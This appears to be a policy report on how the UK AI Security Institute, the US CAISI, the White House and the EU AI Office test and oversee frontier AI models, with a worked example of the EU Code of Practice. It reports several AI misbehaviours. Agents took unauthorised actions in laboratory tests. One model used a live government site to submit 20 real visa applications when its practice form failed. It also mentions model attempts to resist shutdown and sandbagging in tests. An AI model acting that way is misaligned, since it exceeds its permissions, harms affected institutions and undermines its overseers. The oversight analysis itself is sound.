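In August 2026 UK AISI reported that its testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. In the April test, the model had attacked a network because the testers told it to, but the agents in the August report went beyond what the testers had permitted. This raises doubts about how they behave as well as what they can do. TNW counts the institute among the most direct critics of such behaviour, so its dependence on developers has not kept it from publishing awkward results about them.

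### CAISI inside NIST

CAISI also depends on companies' consent, but it has less money and a less settled position in government than the UK institute. NIST, its parent agency, does not regulate companies. According to NIST, when CAISI's mission changed, it renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. The executive branch could therefore revise the terms of testing without asking Congress.

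The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre still received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

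CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently become involved and that staff now had to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Publication matters a great deal to a body that cannot give orders, because customers, journalists and legislators can put pressure on a developer only if they know what the testers found. Unpublished findings can influence only officials and the companies.

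Some of the US government's testing is also moving elsewhere. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises a June 2026 executive order that provides for a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early access. It states that the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for AI models.

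According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), under the White House testing framework the government asks developers to give it access to covered models for up to 30 days before they give them to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, both sets the standards and decides which models they cover. The federation objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Outsiders could not easily check the rest of the framework either, because the administration finished it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

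### The demand for incident reports

In October 2026 the Trump administration told developers for the first time that some disclosure was compulsory, after Anthropic reported that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

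On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had created five days earlier, announced that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which cites no statute, does not define an incident and specifies no penalty. The only agreement the statement mentions is a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers. The companies had signed an accord of voluntary safety principles in late September, which Trump called "morally binding".

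The task force's later steps did not turn the demand into law. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other failures. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published recommended practices, which Hoefer describes as voluntary, for handling incidents during training.

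On 17 October the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the public wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat". The task force was then still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and had 120 days to make recommendations to the president. On 12 November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Michael had described progress on national standards for reporting, which suggests the standards were unfinished.

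By early December, the White House task force's demand for reports had not given any federal body the legal power to compel them or to examine models. A Pentagon official was designing the reporting system, and CAISI's parent agency had contributed voluntary guidance. Developers that ignored the demand would risk a serious dispute with the White House, which may well be enough to make most of them comply, but the task force had not named any law they would be breaking.

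Other parts of the government do have powers that affect developers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that the Justice Department announced in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It can pursue companies that break existing laws, but none of its six listed tasks is to collect incident reports. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) argued that the government was gaining "de facto distribution authority" over the strongest models, on the assumption that Anthropic and OpenAI could not release them until officials had approved the list of partners. That would give the government real power over who may receive a model, without legislation. It would not oblige a developer to submit a model to CAISI.

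A bill introduced by the Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran would give developers of designated models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable events would include a model's attempts to resist shutdown and the theft of its weights. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. CAISI is part of the same department, but the bill would not require developers to submit models for testing.

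The companies have promised to supervise themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that they would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee, due to meet by 31 January 2027, would review whether they kept to the accord. Outside auditors may have the same problem as the institutes, since the Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

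### The case for keeping testing apart from regulation

The British government deliberately kept its institute separate. Oliver Ilott, then its director, said in 2024 that governments' "core problem" with AI was "one of ignorance". According to Digital Watch, he thought that creating one institution for every AI risk would be like "duplicating government itself". He wanted each part of government to handle the risks in its own field, while the institute concentrated on the most advanced models. His view explains why the work is divided, but whether testers do better work without the power to punish depends on how developers and testers behave.

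One argument for testing without legal powers is that developers show more to a body that cannot fine them. Internal test results given to a regulator may become evidence for a penalty, so a company's lawyers will want to hand over as little as the law allows. The Centre for Future Generations doubted for this reason that companies would trust the AI Office. CAISI's access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed and UK AISI's early access to Mythos Preview are consistent with this argument.

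It is hard to know how much of that access came from the lack of penalties. The AI Office could not compel anyone until August 2026, so there is little to compare that access with. Developers also have other reasons to please governments, which buy their products and can restrict their sales. In June 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, cutting off foreign users.

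The more serious objection is that a developer can withdraw access it has granted. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release in September 2026, and Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Access can also depend on a foreign government. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with the British before release, then dropped the request. Voluntary testing is least reliable when it would be most useful, because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

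A law like the AI Act would only partly solve this, because it gives the AI Office little power before release. The Office's advantage over the institutes comes after release, when it can demand access to a model that the developer would prefer not to show.

Speed is the second supposed advantage. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model. The AI Office has to consult, hear the provider and adopt formal decisions. Digital Watch said in 2024 that the Office's AI Safety unit might react slowly because it was part of a large hierarchy.

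The institutes can publish results quickly partly because their findings have no legal consequences. Regulators must follow procedures that protect companies from mistaken decisions, which slows them down. An institute can do without these procedures because it makes no decisions about companies. A lack of legal powers does not guarantee publication, though, since CAISI cannot fine anyone and still stopped publishing. Quick publication seems to depend more on whether politicians interfere with the testers.

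The argument that institutes without legal powers find it easier to recruit staff is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Public bodies compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. A researcher may prefer running experiments to preparing legal cases, and may hesitate to help fine a future employer. *AI Safety Institutes* reports that the British institute hired top researchers from large AI companies and opened an office in San Francisco to be near more of them. But CAISI, which also has no enforcement duties, has lost staff and cannot keep a director. Budgets, stable leadership and interesting access to models probably matter more to recruits than the absence of fines. Staff recruited from developers may also be reluctant to criticise a company they expect to return to.

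Even if all these claims are right, they support only keeping the testers separate from the regulator, and a government can have both. Under President Biden, the US moved towards such a system. His administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to require developers to share information with the Department of Commerce, according to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules* (2024). Later in 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring detailed reports, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models* (2024). The bureau would have collected the reports while the institute in NIST continued testing by agreement. Trump abandoned Biden's AI policies when he returned to office.

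By contrast, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards, as the Associated Press points out. Its testers can buy cars from dealers, so they do not need to worry much about whether manufacturers trust them. AI testers cannot buy a model that its developer has not released.

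## The AI Safety unit and its capacity to examine models

The European Commission's model testers work mainly in the AI Safety unit (internal code A.3), one of the AI Office's six units. When the Commission announced the Office's structure, Eunews (2024) reported that the unit would identify the systemic risks of very capable models, look for measures to reduce them, and develop ways to evaluate and test models. UK AISI began with much the same tasks, but the European unit also helps to enforce the AI Act.

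The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July of that year, covers the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, A.2. The technical staff may have to:

- build tools and benchmarks that measure models' capabilities, reach and systemic risks, and run the evaluations;
- detect and investigate possible infringements, sometimes jointly with member states;
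- follow new technology, the market and emerging risks;
- deal with companies, other governments and scientists.

The Commission wanted people who could attack a model's safeguards, study its internal workings or protect its weights from theft. It also wanted specialists in particular dangers, including cyber-attacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

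Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, described the European method in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026). Researchers start with historical data on a threat, such as biological weapons. They then measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and judge whether the increase puts society as a whole at risk. A model that repeats information found in any library adds little, even if its answers look alarming.

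### From a test result to a legal case

When the Office opened in June 2024, Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CONNECT, became head of the Regulation and Compliance unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) described that unit as the one that would contribute to investigations and sanctions. This suggests that the safety unit would supply technical evidence for the compliance unit to turn into a legal case.

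The recruitment notice suggests the two units now work together more closely than that. Technical specialists and lawyers belong to the same case teams, and the specialists investigate infringements themselves. Paralegals collect evidence and track deadlines, and operations staff keep a record of each provider's correspondence.

If the testers found that a model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent once someone gets round its safeguards, they would probably first raise the result in the technical compliance dialogues that the Office already holds with providers. If the provider disputed the result or did nothing, the lawyers would identify which of the provider's duties it concerned, and the team could demand the provider's test records or access for a formal evaluation. The testers would have to document their methods well enough to withstand a challenge from the provider. The team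 would then draft preliminary findings, and the Commission would decide.

UK AISI can publish a score with an account of the uncertainty, as it did for Mythos Preview, because its results are not used to build legal cases. The AI Office's testers have to do the same science and also show how the result bears on a legal duty, which takes more staff for each model.

### Who works in the unit

In February 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission expected to need about 100 people for the AI Office, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within. By May the planned number had risen to more than 140.

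In June 2024 the AI Office's only vacant senior posts were the two that mattered most for testing models, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Office, ran the unit herself until the end of 2025. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would lead the unit, but he did not get the job.

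The unit still attracted some well-qualified people. Transformer's article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, names three early recruits: Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the American research organisation RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. The Commission had also hired 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024.

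Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported the choice of a permanent head on 19 December. Delescluse took over in January 2026 and was still described as the unit's head when enforcement began that August. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico article, describes him as a long-serving Commission official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. The choice is defensible because the head has to get cases through the Commission and it helps to know how it reaches decisions, but it leaves the unit dependent on others for scientific leadership.

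The lead scientific adviser should provide some of the unit's capacity to examine models. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission filled the post only around the start of enforcement, more than a year and a half later. It chose Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control. Verification here means using mathematics to check whether a system can behave in ways its designers have ruled out. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on systems whose behaviour is partly random, and he will support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models.

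### Thirty-six people

Reports from the summer of 2026 give different staff numbers, partly because they count different groups. On 28 July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the AI Safety unit alone, which evaluates the most advanced models. A few days later, Politico counted 37 in the same unit, which it called "A3", according to the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

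The Regulation and Compliance unit is about the same size. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71, which leaves 34 or 35 for compliance.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given a higher figure some weeks or months earlier. She told a Polish member of the European Parliament in a reply that the whole Office had more than 140 staff and the AI Safety unit over 40. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. People may have left before the journalists counted, or the Commission may have included temporary staff whom the journalists did not. Either way, the unit had roughly 40 people when it gained its powers.

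McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring companies. The recruitment notice does not support the claim that such a team was ready to start. The Commission expected about 40 new posts across both units during 2027, if the budget allowed, and candidates had until 8 September 2026 to register interest.

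### Pay, passports and short contracts

The Office's job advertisements offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said this would be good pay in almost any other sector but could not compete for people with AI expertise. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million a year.

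The rules on who can apply may hurt recruitment as much as the pay does. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard selection test. The Commission also tries to balance nationalities, though this appears to be more a political preference than a fixed rule. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface thought the pool of Europeans with the right skills was very small in any case, and that many of them preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

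The posts planned for 2027 come with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. In May 2025 it advertised posts in the compliance unit at administrator grades AD5 to AD12, with a deadline of 2 June (European Commission, 2025). Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a civil-society group that follows the AI Act, told Politico that money was not everything and that the Office also needed competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. A one-year contract is a weak offer to a researcher who would have to leave a permanent job and move to Brussels.

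The unit has also lost some of the people it managed to hire. At least two members of the AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in early 2025, confirmed in mid-2026 that he had left. The UK government loses staff to AI companies too. Canal told Axios that several of his contacts there had resigned at short notice for jobs at OpenAI.

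### Outside testers and the Commission's own equipment

A small unit can examine more models if outside evaluators do some of the work. The AI Office already uses them, although The Next Web reported that they and the Office had struggled to get access to some models before August 2026. EquiStamp has worked with both the EU and the UK governments on their approaches. The citizenship rule in the recruitment notice applies to the Commission's own employees, so contracts also offer a way round it. However, independent evaluators are still in short supply.

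The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's 60 members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of technology on society. They advise the AI Office and national authorities, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation.

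The advisory panel's sixty experts outnumber the whole AI Safety unit, but they cannot replace permanent staff. Around the start of enforcement, Politis reported that the panel had only recently held its first meeting. The unit's staff still have to obtain the model, prepare the tests and defend the results against the provider's lawyers. The panel is probably most useful for judging whether a method is sound or a result is worrying.

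The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. The German trade publication etailment, relaying a September 2026 report by the technology site Heise, adds that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not discuss details. Such facilities would make the Commission's legal powers easier to use. It can demand a model's weights, but a company would have a strong objection to handing them over if officials had nowhere safe to keep them. The recruitment notice fits this plan, since it includes roles for specialists in protecting weights and in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine.

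The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT, the Office's parent department. It can help examine models' hacking skills, but is probably much less able to help with the risks of loss of control or manipulation.

### Evaluators inside the developer

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluations", planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as assessments by qualified outsiders who have "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An ordinary test gives outsiders one version of a model for a limited time, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow a model through its later versions, read logs of the company's internal use, and ask its engineers about problems.

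The Commission's right to employee-level access lasts only as long as each decision allows. Embedded evaluators might also see models that the company uses only internally, which the Commission's powers largely do not cover. They would still need the company's consent to examine those models.

The invitation was for proposals, so the Office had not yet settled how such a scheme would work. It wanted advice on questions such as:

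- whether the AI Office or someone else should grade evaluators, and how to credit earlier work that they cannot discuss publicly;
- whether access should include training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods;
- whether evaluators should stay continuously or visit from time to time;
- what they may publish, and for how long a company may delay or black out their findings.

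Another possible topic was independence, including a waiting period before evaluators change employers and regular rotation of the people inside each company. The Commission did not list who would pay the evaluators, although an evaluator whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient.

Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed a more direct version, in which the EU would put its own safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Official teams would solve the problem of who pays, and they could report what they learned straight to the Commission. But companies would have more reason to be guarded around them, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand access for an evaluation without clearly allowing a permanent presence. The proposal would also strain staffing, since three officials at each of five developers would take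 15 of the unit's 36 staff, not counting anyone needed to analyse what they sent back.

Martino Lena argues that access alone would leave an important gap, because developers make judgments that look like technical details. Her clearest example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model was capable but unwilling. A model that completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 20 and refused 50 would score 80% by this method, but 30% if refusals counted as failures.

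She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and to require them to explain each choice. That would help most where officials rely on a company's own results. When the Commission's testers run an evaluation themselves, they decide how to count refusals, and they may be able to test a version without the safeguards. This is a reason for the Office to keep its own technical staff even if embedded evaluators become common.

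### Comparison with UK AISI

UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The size of its lead over the AI Office depends on which part of the Office is used for comparison.

| Part of the AI Office | Staff in 2026 | UK AISI, August 2025 | UK staff for each EU one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | More than 140 | About 250 | Fewer than 2 |
| AI Safety and compliance units | 71 | About 250 | About 3.5 |
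| AI Safety unit | 36 | About 250 | About 7 |
| Technical staff in the AI Safety unit | Roughly 20 to 40 | About 90 | About 2 to 4 |

The closest comparison is between technical staff. The whole Office is too broad a measure, because it also funds robotics and promotes the use of AI. Comparing the safety unit with all 250 British staff exaggerates the gap, because the unit can rely on compliance lawyers and the Commission's central services. The European figure for technical staff is an estimate based on Virkkunen's statement that most of the unit's 40 or so people had technical backgrounds.

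The UK institute's early lead owed a lot to how the government set it up. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the UK institute had, within three months, hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, about as quickly. UK AISI can pay more than usual civil-service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy, as with "great startups within government".

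The budgets cannot be compared as closely. The UK's start-up funding was more than twice the EU's, but the EU's had to cover the whole Office. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that UK AISI spends about $80 million a year. The AI Safety unit's salaries would total between $2 million and $4.3 million a year if all 36 people earned within the advertised range. That excludes computing, contractors and overheads, which may well cost more than the salaries, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these two figures, though probably still large.

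### Would 160 supervisors be enough?

Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The Commission's Virkkunen promised 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, according to the European Business Review. In May 2026 Voss and four members from other parties wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

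Whether 160 staff is too many depends on what they do. The Office could manage with fewer if it mainly checks companies' reports and commissions outside tests when something looks wrong. If it examines each major model itself, 160 looks modest compared with the UK. UK AISI has about 90 technical staff, and adding a compliance unit of today's size would bring the total to about 125. That would leave 35 for management, operations and the products that the Digital Omnibus put under the Office's supervision. The unit's 36 people, including managers, amount to nine for each of the four main areas of systemic risk, and they have to follow every leading developer.

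A higher staffing target would not help if the Office could not fill the posts. Farrell's remarks suggest that Pour Demain understands this, and the early vacancies support the point. Better pay, longer contracts and a way to employ non-Europeans might add more capacity in the next two years than authorising more jobs.

If the Commission filled all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people, 49 short of Pour Demain's figure of 160. The shortfall would be larger than that, because some of the compliance staff work on other parts of the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded in October that criticism of the Office's resources had continued after enforcement began. The Commission has made even the 40 posts conditional on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Whether it can pay for 160 people by 2030 also depends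 on the long-term budget.

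## The AI Office's part in the code of practice

Because its AI Safety unit is so small, the AI Office has to get most of its information about a model from the company that made it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what the company should send and when. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs.

### Why a regulator wanted a voluntary code

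The AI Act states providers' duties in general terms. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and adequately protect the model against cyber-attacks. The Act does not specify whether a report after twelve days is late, or whether the model must be secure only against criminal gangs or also against foreign intelligence services. If the legislators had put such details in the Act, they would have had to amend it whenever the technology changed.

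Under Article 56, the AI Office must facilitate the drafting of codes of practice, with input from providers, civil society, industry and academia, as the law firm Akin's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116* adds that the Office could invite every provider of a general-purpose model to take part. The companies under supervision therefore help write the details of their own duties. They know best how developers train and test models, but they also have an interest in keeping the duties light.

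### From the first plenary to the final text

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. They came from model providers, downstream firms, civil society and universities, among others. Member state representatives and foreign observers also took part in the process.

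The participants worked in four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all providers. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Independent experts led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists expertise, experience, independence, and gender and geographic balance among the criteria for choosing them. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* gives the number of experts as 13. Nine of them were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

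The experts wrote the drafts and the AI Office published them. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the plan was for four rounds of drafting, ending in April 2025. Participants commented on each draft in writing and in meetings. The AI Office had expected the third draft in mid-February, but it appeared in March. The final text was due in May, but the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before providers' duties began.

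The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version.

The AI Office had more control over the process than over the wording. It issued the call, organised the meetings, set the timetable and answered questions about what the Act meant, while the Commission appointed the chairs. The Commission also decided which companies the safety chapter would cover, a question the experts could not settle. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and had repeatedly told the Office about this assumption. They warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they wanted the Commission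 to raise it or make it easier for companies to contest.

Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the member states' AI Board then had to judge whether the code was good enough. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that the Commission had formally confirmed the code as a way to comply with the Act.

In July 2026 the European Union rewrote this rule in the Digital Omnibus. The Commission now makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the change mainly affects the member states, which used to share the assessment through the Board and now advise on it. Before the change, the Commission explained that the old wording also allowed it to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The new paragraph omits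 that option.

### One release under the Safety and Security chapter

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. As a hypothetical example, a company called Calder has signed the code. On 1 February 2027, it notifies the Commission that it is developing Calder 3, one of the most advanced models. It plans to release the model on 1 June.

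Calder first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it keeps systemic risks acceptable. It has to complete the framework within four weeks of the notification, by 1 March, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes Calder's levels of risk, the safeguards it would need at each level, and the points in development at which it will run quick tests. Calder must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The safety institutes have no right to such a forecast. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, shows what the document might look like for a hypothetical developer.

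Next, Calder identifies the risks. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

It also has to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, but it has more freedom to decide which of these are serious. It writes scenarios for each risk it identifies, such as a criminal group using Calder 3 to break into hospital networks.

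Calder then analyses each risk. It gathers information about what attackers can already do, tests the model, works out how the harm might come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The tests must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and the testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as a real attacker could. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in tests.

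The company judges the results against its own criteria. Suppose Calder has decided that a model reaches its top cyber level if it can take over a defended test network in half of its attempts, and Calder 3 succeeds in 40%. The code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and for later improvements in the model. With a margin of 15 percentage points, Calder has to treat the level as reached, because 40 plus 15 is more than 50, but with a margin of 5 points it does not. The margin must be "appropriate", but the code gives no figure. If Calder 3 reaches the top level, Calder also has to define a higher one, because the code requires that there always be at least one level the model has not reached.

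Calder may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. For example, it might filter dangerous requests, check that jailbreaks do not easily defeat the filter, and then offer the strongest cyber functions only to vetted customers.

Calder also has to protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its security must withstand disloyal insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It has to prepare for a much more capable attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, only if it should expect one given what the model can do. Its other duties include encrypting the model's weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. A provider is exempt from these security measures if its model is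 less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

By the release on 1 June, the AI Office should have the Model Report, in which Calder explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report also includes Calder's plans for developing the model over the next six months and its test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the Office considers Calder to be acting in good faith, Calder may send the full report up to 15 business days late, on 22 June, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Office could then receive most of the evidence three weeks after customers receive the model. Calder does not need the Office's approval to release the model, so officials read the report after the company has decided to release it.

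Calder must update the report at least every six months while Calder 3 is among its most capable models, with a few exceptions. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. If a planned change to the model would do that, Calder must update the report before the change reaches customers.

Calder also has to report serious incidents, with a deadline that depends on the harm:

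| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If Calder finds out on 10 August that criminals used Calder 3 to break into a hospital's network, it has until 15 August to report the breach. If the attack caused lasting damage to the hospital's operations, the deadline would probably be 12 August. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and Calder's response. Calder then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident,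 and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to report early.

The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Calder has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

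### What outside evaluators should get

In addition to Calder's own tests, the chapter requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model can be one that the company released before the code appeared in July 2025 and never put through the code's procedure, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The other exception is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

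The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They should receive enough access, information, computing power and time. Access can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and gives a public call of the same length as an example of a proper search for evaluators. If Calder needed both, one after the other, it would have to publish the call by about 6 April to release the model on 1 June. A company and its evaluators may well disagree about what counts as "adequate" access.

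After the release, Calder must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to choose them. If they follow its disclosure rules, Calder may not retaliate against them, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's terms for outside evaluation with the practices of eight developers. These include Meta and three Chinese companies, none of which has signed the code, so the terms can be used to assess companies that never agreed to them.

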